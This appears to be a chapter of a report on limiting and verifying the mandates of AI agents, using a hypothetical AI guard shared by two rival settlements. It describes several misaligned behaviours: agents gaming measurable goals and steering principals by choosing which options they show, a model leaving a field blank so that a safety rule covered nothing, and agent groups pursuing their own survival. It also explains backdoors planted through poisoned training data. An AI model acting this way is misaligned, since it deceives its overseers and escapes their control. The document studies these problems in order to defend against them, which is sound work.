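The code could forbid people to sell their claims, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. It could also delay distributing most of the universe's resources. The supplement considers distributing 10% at first, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Later rounds would reward anyone who made a million copies of himself between rounds, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person. Under such a rule, somebody would have to track who is a copy of whom in every settlement. The watchmen are the obvious candidates, so a fairer distribution would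 probably require giving them a wider mandate.

### Surveillance and the authors' condition

Forethought expects the watchman to need fairly extensive surveillance. It has to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch unauthorised spacecraft or disable the watchman itself, so it may have to monitor every large industrial facility. Forethought compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a device that everybody would wear so that a monitoring system could spot someone preparing a catastrophe, but hopes that watching large-scale industry will be enough. That would probably reveal fast probes, because launching them takes a lot of energy, but it could miss suffering if a modest computer can hold a mind that feels pain.

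Surveillance could be looser where less is at stake. A few people avoiding their galactic taxes would do little harm, but checks for weapons that could cause vacuum decay have to catch everyone who has one. The AI enforcer would therefore need enough access for the strictest check. Once it had inspected a workshop for these weapons, only its design would stop it from using whatever else it saw there.

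Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, since tools that find terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems with precise limits and prove that the systems keep to them, using methods such as structured transparency, which reveals only the information a particular check needs. But it calls this a crux, and would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that a watchman would enforce only the narrow code.

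### Expanding in steps

A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* thought that people should try things out near home first. Everybody would get ten times their present resources, then ten times that, and so on, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong, instead of receiving a share of the whole universe at once. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so there would be about 13 steps before anybody needed another star.

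Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) estimates that the expansion of space puts roughly one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year. Delaying settlement beyond the solar system by 10,000 years would therefore lose only about two parts in a million. During the delay, people could watch AI enforcers run colonies around the Sun, close enough to repair the enforcers or switch them off. This would not show how settlements behave after a million years of separation, but it would reveal the mistakes that appear in the first few centuries.

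This fits well with Forethought's plan, which would delay the first probes until people have chosen a code and preferably until technology is near its limits. Both require that nobody leaves early. If a probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, a watchman following at 99.9% needs about 110 years to catch it for each year of its head start. The watchman never catches a probe that is equally fast. Control over departures is therefore needed first in the solar system, where the great powers already have rockets and would have to agree on who exercises that control.

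## How the limits of a mandate are written

Somebody has to write down what a guard may do, whether it controls rocket launches or a few sluice gates, and no list will cover every case. Suppose the right response at the reservoir depends on just 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is night, whether the valley's tanks are full and whether the man on the shore is carrying a barrel. That makes 2²⁰ combinations, slightly over a million. If the two councils settled one combination every minute, day and night, they would need about two years, and their list would still omit any relevant fact they hadn't thought of.

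### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover some circumstances, and practically all contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that people who give an AI an objective have the same problem as people who write contracts. They don't think of some circumstances, they leave out others that would take too much work to describe, and they leave out others where nobody could check afterwards what happened.

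Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The designer forgot to mention a vase in its path, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because he knows that breaking it to save a few steps would be foolish, that his employer would be angry and might dock his pay, and that a court would probably take the employer's side. Courts and shared norms add the missing term to his contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same norms.

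Today's language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, and would rarely need a warning about the vase. At the reservoir, though, the hill people may think the water they stored in winter is theirs, while the valley people think all the water belongs to everyone. Even a guard that predicts very well what people consider reasonable will get two different answers, and no court exists to choose between them.

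In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) also draws on their work to warn that capable agents are likely to achieve goals that are easy to measure at the expense of goals that are hard to measure. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, may make a profit by means its owner would hate. Similarly, a guard judged only on the number of poisonings has a reason to keep everybody away from the water, even if this damages trust between two settlements, which is harder to measure.

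### Who decides when the mandate is silent

A contract that cannot settle every case in advance can still specify who decides the rest. Economists call the power to decide those cases "residual control". When an AI agent's mandate does not settle a case, there are roughly four options: the agent does nothing, asks its principals, follows the purpose of the mandate as best it can, or refers the case to a panel.

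Doing nothing favours whoever benefits from the status quo. An agent that takes no action can still monitor the situation or put off the decision, which Ferreira distinguishes from deliberately refraining. Asking the principals keeps authority with them, but it takes time.

Suppose that in some unforeseen case the right intervention would save 100 and a mistaken one would cost 300. If the agent thinks the intervention is right with probability p, acting beats doing nothing when

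100p > 300(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 75%. Now suppose it can ask, and that its principals always know the answer, but the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 80. Acting at once is better than asking only if

100p − 300(1 − p) > 80p,

so the agent should be about 94% sure before it acts alone. If the delay would destroy most of the benefit, leaving only 20, the threshold falls to 79%. An agent should therefore have more discretion in fast emergencies, but in this example it should never act alone on less than 75% confidence.

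Asking is worth less when there are two principals, because they may not agree. If there is a 50% chance that the councils will fail to agree, and the agent then does nothing, asking is worth only 40p and the threshold drops from 94% to 83%. Disagreement therefore leaves more to the agent, and a council that expects the agent's judgement to favour it would have a reason to prolong the disagreement.

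Following a mandate's purpose works well when the parties share one. But the hill may have signed to stop poisoners, while the valley hoped a guard would also embarrass the hill into using less water. The agent would then have to decide whose purpose counts. A panel could decide instead, and Neyman's watchman and Forethought's each have some outside body to interpret or update their rules. But a panel whose decisions bind both sides is a small court, and parties that can agree on its members have already solved part of the problem that made them appoint a guard.

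The four options also combine quite well. If there is time, the agent asks; otherwise, it takes whichever step is easiest to undo and keeps people alive until somebody answers.

### The law of agency

Courts long ago developed a similar rule for human agents in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Before the telegraph, a ship's captain could be months away from the owners of his cargo. If the cargo was rotting and he could not reach them, he could sell it, provided the sale was necessary and he acted in good faith. In *Springer v Great Western Railway*, reported in 1921, an English court held a railway liable because it sold a delayed load of tomatoes when it could have contacted the owner first.

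Lawyers distinguish several kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or otherwise conveyed. Some of this authority is express, such as an instruction to "close the gate if you find poison". The rest is implied and covers whatever the job normally requires, so a gate guard may grease the hinges without asking.

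Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Suppose the valley council tells a mechanic that the guard buys its own spare parts, but privately forbids the guard to spend more than ten sacks of grain. If the guard orders parts worth fifteen sacks, the mechanic can still collect from the council, because the council led him to believe that the guard could buy them. That belief has to come from something the principal said or did, so the guard cannot create this authority by boasting about its powers.

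An agent also has duties to people it doesn't work for. If it wrongs an outsider, it is generally liable even when its principal ordered the act, and the principal may be liable as well. Under this rule, an agent that wronged the herders could not excuse itself by saying the councils had ordered it to.

Kolt finds that this body of law describes well what can go wrong with AI agents. His example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back or ask for consent, whether it can pass work to other agents, and who pays if somebody gets hurt. Courts have dealt with versions of these questions for centuries, and economists have studied the same difficulties as principal–agent problems.

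Agency law's remedies fit AI agents much worse. Principals normally control agents by rewarding them, watching them and suing them. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale. An employee who wants to keep his job and his house has reasons to behave that an AI agent may lack. The legal definition of agency is another obstacle. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, so a court would probably treat the software as a tool of whoever runs it.

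Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to establish who is liable for them. He quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI agents to space junk because people launch them and then forget them, with no framework for working out who set them up or who may turn them off. Where governance is not settled, liability is the hardest part to provide, because somebody has to hear the claim and make the loser pay. The distinctions between kinds of authority are still useful there, because the parties can write them into a mandate without a court.

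### Which law an agent should follow

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different way to fill gaps. They argued that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. They wanted these agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and legal duties to apply to the agents directly. They pointed out that current models can read the laws as written, whereas earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating a few rules into code.

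This would save the councils a lot of drafting, since they wouldn't need to add "do not kill anyone" to the guard's instructions. But the hill and the valley have different laws, and the guard needs some way to combine them.

An AI guard shared by two settlements could obey every prohibition that either one has, but then the hill council could disable it by passing a law against closing the hill's gates. If the guard obeyed only the prohibitions they share, either settlement could remove one by repealing its own version. The councils could prevent both by having the guard follow the laws as they stood on the day of signing, though these would slowly go out of date. A guard between states could use the few rules of international law that bind every state, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but these don't help with dividing up a reservoir.

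Agreement on a few laws is still useful, because in this proposal the law restrains the agent and never adds to its powers. If the settlements agree only on a law against murder, the guard can refuse to commit murder, which makes its mandate narrower and safer. Partial agreement does harm only if somebody treats it as authority to enforce the law on everyone.

### What developers write for their models

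Some AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These are probably the most widely used attempts to write limits for AI agents, but the companies mostly had in mind office workers and shoppers who can turn to ordinary courts.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

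Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives two examples of limits on an agent's authority. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a precise scope, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must never cross those limits, even if that would serve the user's interests. In the second example, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model should stop even though the payment is within the limit.

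These examples suggest a good rule for gaps: an agent may use the purpose of its mandate to do less than the text allows, but not more. The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new spec also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. He quotes its authors' view that a model which only follows instructions literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". They also think that a model which privately decides what people really want makes them less able to choose for themselves.

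Controlling side effects used to be a "root" principle, beyond the control of users and developers, but is now a user-level one, which they can override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that clearer guidance on authorisation came with the change. thezvi regrets the change, but mentions an assessment by Opus, an AI model, that it made no practical difference. At the reservoir, the councils would be the users, but the side effects would fall largely on the herders. The herders would then have to rely on other parts of the document, such as its requirement to minimise harm.

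OpenAI also rules out something like Yudkowsky's Sysop. It explains in *Our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*, its AI must never expand its work beyond what people have authorised, and should fail a task if it can't complete it without breaking the rules. This is sensible for a task like booking a hotel, but people may die if an AI guard fails at its task, so its makers can't assume that stopping is the safe choice.

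Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, warns that "Rules often fail to anticipate every situation". But it says rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgement may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate it. An AI guard between two hostile settlements meets all three conditions. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

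Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue rather than take drastic unilateral action, partly because Claude may lack context or someone may be deceiving it. It also wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethics, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Anthropic describes the overseers as "appropriately sanctioned humans", which assumes somebody has settled who they are. If the hill council orders the guard to stop and the valley council orders it to carry on, each will consider itself the appropriate overseer.

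Claude should treat instructions from people who are not its principals as information, not as orders, but it should still be considerate, honest and decent to them. If it negotiates for somebody, it shouldn't lie to the other side, though it doesn't represent that side's interests. The herders could thus expect such a guard to answer truthfully if they asked why the gate was shut, but they would have no say in whether it opened.

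OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution. A developer's document is therefore evidence of how the company intends its models to behave, and a principal who needs a firm limit will want part of it enforced outside the model.

### A mandate that software can read

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Bucci and Lu want delegated authority to be limited in the same way, with an end date and a way to withdraw it. If a system cannot establish that an action is authorised, it should refuse.

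Engineers can put such limits in a digitally signed file, which other software checks before it carries out a command. The reservoir guard's file might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The hill council and the valley council, each with its own digital signature |
| Permitted actions | Read the sensors and cameras; sound the alarm; close a gate for up to 12 hours if two sensors detect poison |
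| Resources | 14 water sensors, 6 cameras facing the shore, the alarm, gates 1 to 4 |
| Spending cap | 10 sacks of grain a month from a joint store, for batteries and repairs |
| Expiry | One year after signing, unless both councils renew |
| Further delegation | May show sensor readings to a repairer; may pass on no other power |
| Revocation | At once if both councils agree; after seven days' notice if only one wants it |
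| Anything else | Refuse, sound the alarm and ask both councils |

The 12-hour limit is meant to stop the guard from using thirst as a punishment. The resources field keeps the guard out of people's storehouses. The week's notice protects against a council that would dismiss the guard the evening before a poisoning, because it gives the other side time to fill its tanks and post sentries. However, it also means the guard may stay for a week against the wishes of one of its principals.

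Several of these entries are harder to get right than they look. Bucci and Lu point out that a principal may revoke an authority while the agent is using it, so the mandate should state whether a half-closed gate finishes closing. They recommend refusing by default even during a network outage. At the reservoir, however, either gate position can cause harm if the guard loses contact, because an open gate can let poison through and a shut one leaves the valley without water.

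Delegation is risky because conditions tend to get lost. The guard might pass "close gate 3" to another program without the words "for up to 12 hours". In 2014, Google researchers published a design for tokens called "macaroons". A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on but cannot remove any. This protects only the restrictions that somebody thought to add. Bucci and Lu add that agents built on language models choose their methods as they go, so nobody can fully foresee which permissions a job will need. The list of permissions will sometimes be too tight for the agent to do its job, or so loose that it gives the agent powers it never needed.

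Suppose that one spring night a barrel of poison breaks open in the middle of the reservoir. Two sensors detect it, and the guard closes all four gates, as it is allowed to. When the councils wake up, they easily agree to extend the 12-hour limit because they both want the same thing. But their tanks hold only two days of water, and the poison will take weeks to clear by itself. Opening the spillway would flush it out in a day, but into the side valley where the herders are camping.

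The spillway isn't among the guard's resources, so the guard refuses to open it and asks the councils. Both immediately sign an amendment adding it, and the signatures are genuine. Opening the spillway would also serve the mandate's purpose of keeping the settlements' water safe, and a panel with a judge from each settlement would probably allow it. Of the four ways to fill a gap in the mandate, only doing nothing protects the herders, and it leaves the settlements without water on the third day.

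The file doesn't specify the guard's duties to people outside the settlements. The councils had no right to poison the herders, so they could not give that right to the guard, but the software that checks signatures can't detect this. Because the guard must refuse any action that the councils haven't added to the list, the file covers every possible action, but it doesn't fully settle what the guard has a right to do.

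The councils could add a field that forbids any action likely to kill or seriously injure an outsider, whoever authorises it. The guard would then warn the herders and open the spillway once they had moved. The water would still ruin their pasture, and the compensation Nozick would require would be worth far more than ten sacks of grain.

### Agreements between agents

Somebody therefore has to make a deal with the herders. If the herders have an AI agent, it and the guard could settle the matter in seconds, perhaps with the guard promising the herders spring grazing near the reservoir for the next ten years. The guard's mandate does not allow this, and *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a general reason why it shouldn't.

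Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, focuses mainly on how much work it takes to achieve something. He uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and a fixed amount of information. A group of agents may do better than any of its members and still have less grasp than a single system with their combined resources, because the group uses some of its work to organise itself. A group of 10,000 agents, roughly the number that OpenAI used for a mathematical proof in September 2026, contains almost 50 million pairs that might have to deal with each other. If one agent directs the others, there are only 9,999 links.

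He argues that this organising can create commitments and goals that no user assigned, including the goal of keeping the group going. If a society of agents gained authority over how its members cooperate, it could direct more and more of their work towards its own survival. He would therefore train agents to leave authority over social arrangements with their users, even when other agents try to redirect them. For AI projects, he points to the savings from having a human-directed agent keep records and assign work.

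The point about efficiency is strongest when all the agents work for one user. Here, nobody is in charge of both the settlements and the herders, so no single person can direct their agents, and leaving the arrangements to the users means relying on people who have so far agreed on very little. The worry about authority is more serious here, because if the guard and the herders' agent set up a joint office to manage grazing rights, with its own budget and staff of agents, they will have created the beginnings of a government that none of their users chose.

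A reasonable compromise is for agents to negotiate and draft agreements, and for their users to sign them. This is slow, because councils take much longer to meet than agents take to exchange offers. The councils could speed things up by approving some small deals in advance, such as a loan of up to 1,000 litres between the settlements, repaid within a week. A ten-year grazing agreement would still need signatures from both councils and from the herders.

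## How compliance with the limits is checked

The guard may ignore the limits the councils write into its mandate. To find out whether it will, the councils could ask engineers to prove properties of its software, have another program check each action before it takes effect, inspect how its makers trained it, or stage situations and watch what it does. Neither council wants to take the other's word for anything, so it matters which people and equipment each method requires them to trust.

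### Proving that software keeps a rule

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. Suppose the specification is that gate 3 never stays shut for more than 12 hours. Testers could try a million sequences of commands and still miss the one that breaks the rule, but a proof covers every sequence. Suppose also that the gate's controller counts the minutes since the gate shut, and when the count reaches 720, it opens the gate and resets the count to zero. The count starts at zero. If it is no higher than 720 in one minute, it will be no higher than 720 in the next, because the controller either adds one to a smaller number or resets the count. So the gate can never stay shut for more than 720 minutes, whatever the guard orders.

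But the specification would let the guard keep the valley short of water for a month by opening the gate for only one second every 12 hours. Even then, the proof would still be correct. The councils could prevent this by also limiting the total hours the gate is closed each week.

A rule like "the valley's tanks never run dry" is harder to check, because it depends on pipes, pumps and people as well as the controller's clock. David Dalrymple, who proposed one of the night watchmen described earlier, and his colleagues set out a three-part framework for such rules in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A specification states the property that people want. A world model describes the results of anything the AI might do. A verifier then uses the model to check that the AI's output meets the specification, or to calculate an upper limit on the chance that it won't. At the reservoir, the verifier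 might prove that the tanks have at most a 1% chance of running dry this year, if the model is right.

Proving anything about a large neural network is very hard, so *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software between the AI and the outside world instead. It assumes the AI may request any action on a fixed menu, in any order, and proves that the software lets through only what the policy allows. Because the proof covers every request the AI could make, it also holds for a more capable AI.

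One test of this method used PocketFlow, a small program for building agents, with a menu of four kinds of action. The policy had three rules: the agent may read files only in its own workspace, may use only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and an automatic checker called Dafny confirmed them in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. The 2009 proof for seL4, an operating system core much larger than PocketFlow, took people about 20 person-years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that AI could reduce the work of verification enough to make it practical for many components, and that securing even some of them leaves an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit.

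Dafny rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that writes them, but it cannot check whether a specification is worth proving. In one experiment, a model that could see the program's source code left a field blank, so the safety rule about that field applied to nothing. The rule also passed three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had added. In the same way, the councils could have a proof that the guard reports every barrel it records, even if the guard records none.

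The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI can have on the world goes through the verified software. A perfect gate controller doesn't stop the guard from persuading a mechanic to shut the gate by hand, and the proof doesn't cover lying. The guarantee also weakens as the menu of actions gets longer, and if the menu includes "run any command", hardly anything is guaranteed. These limits are a strong practical reason to give an agent few powers.

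Better tools will not remove every limit. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states one of them. Suppose the guard runs a calculation and opens the spillway if the calculation ever finishes, so the guard is safe only if the calculation never does. If some rulebook certified every safe program and no unsafe one, anyone could find out whether a given calculation finishes by running it while searching through all possible certificates. Eventually, either the calculation would end or a certificate would turn up. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this question for every calculation, so a checker that never approves a dangerous program must reject some harmless ones. The councils can probably accept this, since they can ask for a guard whose software is easy to certify.

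### Wrong models and vague words

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof is about symbols, while people want to know what will happen in the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code. The proof didn't cover the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

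Proof is even harder for some of the harms that worry people most. Proving that a newly designed virus is harmless would require a model of what it does to a human body. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the advances in biology that such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress.

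*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the framework, accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model only has to err on the safe side. Suppose the valley's tanks hold 120,000 litres, about two days' normal use. Nobody can predict how much people will drink on a hot night, but a proof can use the pumps' maximum rate of 5,000 litres an hour instead. At most 60,000 litres can leave the tanks during a 12-hour closure, so tanks that are at least half full when the gate shuts cannot run dry in that time.

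The safety proof fails if a tank leaks or the valley installs another pump. The defence therefore proposes a monitor that compares events with the model while the system runs. If the tanks lose more than 5,000 litres in an hour, something in the model must be wrong, and a simpler, more cautious controller takes over. The defence also suggests proving safety for a short period and then renewing the proof, which is easier than proving safety for all time.

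Narrower safety claims are also easier to prove. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that the proposals he attacked included DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this requires much less knowledge of biology than proving an arbitrary sequence harmless, but it only protects people from pathogens someone has thought to list.

None of this helps much with a word like "aggression", which better measurements won't define. Dickson's own example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model has to assume that any sentence might manipulate somebody, no AI that speaks can pass the check.

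The councils can replace "aggression" with something a sensor can detect, such as a listed poison within 100 metres of the shore. They can then prove compliance, but only for the listed poisons, and an attacker who has read the list will use a different one. Software can translate written rules into formal ones, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations are mostly correct in form but often wrong in meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives people false confidence that the written rule is being followed.

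Compliance with a short list of banned harms is easy to verify only if instruments can detect those harms. Engineers could write a specification for keeping enriched uranium in a particular store, but probably not for Neyman's ban on extortion between countries, because whether an act is extortion depends on the government's motives.

A proof appeals to parties who distrust each other because each can check it independently. The hill and the valley can both run a proof checker on their own computers, so neither has to believe the other or the guard's makers. Both still have to trust the specification, the world model, the checker and the hardware.

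### Checking each action before it takes effect

Runtime enforcement checks each action against the agent's permissions before the action takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found this method the most mature of those it reviewed and the only one with demonstrated use in production, though the method's guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a system called AgentBound. In their example, an agent wants to launch an advertising campaign. AgentBound turns the request into a standard record of the operation, its target, its details, its risk and the circumstances, and submits the record to three independent authorities:

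- the delegated authorisation, which holds the agent's permissions and spending limits;
- the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules about when the agent should use those permissions and when it should ask a person;
- the site's "action contract", which describes what the action changes, who will see it and whether anyone can undo it.

The agent's permissions allow the campaign launch, but the constitution requires a review. AgentBound ranks verdicts from permit through review to deny and applies the strictest one that results, so the campaign waits until a person approves it. If the permissions had ruled out the launch, no approval could have overridden them. The agent and AgentBound then sign a receipt that identifies the exact rules in force, so an outsider can rerun the decision later.

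Taking the strictest verdict is a good way to keep a mandate narrow, because adding an authority can only remove powers. But it also causes more false alarms. If each of three authorities wrongly stops 2% of legitimate actions, and they err independently, together they stop nearly 6%. An advertiser can tolerate that. But if each council were an authority over the reservoir guard, either could stop it from shutting a gate to block poison heading for the other's tanks.

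This system requires everybody to trust the checking service, its digital keys and whoever wrote the rules, but not the agent. Kaul and colleagues have designed tests of AgentBound's accuracy, its delay and the share of violations it misses, but have not yet reported results.

An action can also create duties afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype built to handle such duties. Deontic logic deals with what someone may, must or must not do. In one example, a payments agent may not make a large payment without approval from a named treasury authority. After paying, it must file a report with the US financial crime agency within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. The policy also states which rule takes priority when two conflict, and the software refuses any action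 that no rule permits.

The example policy is meant to prevent "authority creep". In some financial firms, staff gradually relax the confirmations an agent needs, until a system with very risky powers has only the oversight meant for a cautious trial. With AgenticRei, raising the payment threshold means changing the policy, which leaves a record and can require approval. The councils could still widen the guard's mandate, but they would notice they were doing it.

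AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision in early measurements on a single machine, which is fast enough for a sluice gate. The prototype only simulated the check on whether an approval was genuine. AgenticRei also enforces bans better than duties, because software can block a forbidden payment but cannot make the agent file a report. The software can only track the deadline and alert somebody if the agent misses it. This is a serious gap, because a guard's most important duty is to act when poison arrives.

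### Authority that shrinks with the evidence

A guard's powers may be justified only in the conditions its makers tested. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) links an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it. The paper's prototype governs a trading agent whose owner has set an absolute ceiling of $30,000 per order. In normal markets, the evidence supports orders of up to $10,000 without human approval.

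In one scenario, the market enters a state that the agent's evaluations never covered, so the evaluations are still genuine but no longer apply. The software cuts the limit to $1,000, withdraws permission to trade with real money and requires human approval even for simulated orders. When the market returns to normal, the agent regains its earlier authority.

Each change to the agent's authority also gets a new version number. If the agent got an order approved under version 1 and tries to place it under version 2, the software rejects the order before it reaches the simulated broker. At the reservoir, this would stop a gate command that the guard had prepared before the councils reduced its powers.

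Comparing version numbers took 0.08 millionths of a second, and recalculating the agent's authority took 3.6 millionths. Shajari timed both on a different configuration from the trading one, without networks, databases or the AI model, so a working system would be much slower. His tests show that the mechanism works as he designed it to in one field, but not that it prevents harm.

The limit depends on how much risk a policy tolerates as well as on the evidence. When Shajari gave the same facts to a policy that tolerated more risk, the agent could still make real trades, with a limit of $5,000. The hill and the valley could likewise agree about how well the guard's sensors work and still disagree about what the guard should be allowed to do.

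Reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for its reliability no longer applies suits a trader better than a guard. Suppose a guard's sensors have a good record in clear water, and a flood turns the reservoir brown. That record no longer applies, so the guard loses the power to shut the gates and can only warn people. But a flood is a good time to poison a reservoir, and an attacker who knew the rule could stir up mud to trigger it. The councils would need to send people to the gates whenever the guard lost control of them.

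### What a check on single actions misses

Permitted actions can together produce a result the principals never wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of agents carrying out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. An agent that shuts one gate and is then blocked from its next action may leave things worse than if it had never started.

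De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, researchers at the bank Santander, argue in *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) that an agent can steer people by choosing which options they see. Suppose the guard tells the councils that they can either ration the valley or fence off the shore, and leaves out a cheap repair to the hill's leaking pipe. It has broken no rule about gates, and both councils think the decision was theirs. Their remedy is to have software outside the agent's control generate the options and determine which ones reach the person deciding. In simulated financial cases, this prevented the agent from guaranteeing an outcome, although some options still came up disproportionately often.

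The risk grows with the gap in ability between an agent and its principals. A council that knows its own pipes may notice the missing option, but a government that relies on a superintelligence for its information about the world may not.

### Inspection among rivals

So far, the councils have had to trust whoever runs the checks. If the checking software runs on the hill's computers, the valley will want to look inside them, and the hill will worry about what else the valley might see. The usual answer is "structured transparency", which means arranging an inspection to reveal only what a particular check needs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides this into five requirements.

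Suppose the people in the valley want to know whether the hill people's storehouse contains poison, and the hill people want to keep their food stocks secret. The two sides build a sealed box that tests the air for poison and lights a green or red lamp.

| Requirement | At the storehouse |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The valley never sees the contents |
| Output privacy | The lamp reveals nothing about the food |
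| Input verification | The hill has not taken the box to a different building |
| Output verification | The box really carried out the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question without both councils' keys |

It is easy to underestimate how much protection output privacy requires. If the valley could ask the box any ten yes-or-no questions about the number of sacks, it could identify the exact number from 1,024 possibilities. The councils therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

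Cryptographers have found ways to prove a fact without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed one for nuclear warheads and explained it with marbles. One side has two cups and wants to show an inspector that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. It brings two bags, each supposedly holding enough marbles to bring either cup up to 100, and the inspector chooses which bag to pour into which cup. If the side being inspected is honest, both cups end up with 100 marbles and the inspector learns nothing more. If the cups held different numbers, that side could prepare a bag to suit each one, but the inspector would pour the bags into the wrong cups half the time. If they repeat the test ten times with new bags each time, a cheat has about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection.

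### Confirming how an AI was trained

Rivals who share an AI guard would want to know that its makers trained it on the agreed charter and on nothing that gives it a secret loyalty. They can start by agreeing on the charter, training program and data, and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each, which would change if even one comma were altered.

Inspectors then have to confirm that the developer used these materials. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that the chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors could rerun random stretches of the training and check whether they get the same snapshots. If the developer tampered with 1% of the stretches and the inspectors rerun 300, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it tampered with a single stretch out of 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Because computers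 round numbers slightly differently, inspectors also have to allow small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

Rerunning the training does not help if the agreed data already contain something harmful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The response was only gibberish, and a loyalty to one government would probably be harder to plant. But if 250 such documents were hidden among 100 million, inspectors who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. Both sides would need to screen all the data, presumably with their own AI systems.

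Examining a finished model may not be enough to show that it complies with the limits. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give some kinds of model a hidden response that no practical test will find. One of their methods tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Rivals can guard against this method by choosing the numbers together. Each side seals a secret number in an envelope, they open the envelopes at the same time, and training starts from the sum, which neither side can control.

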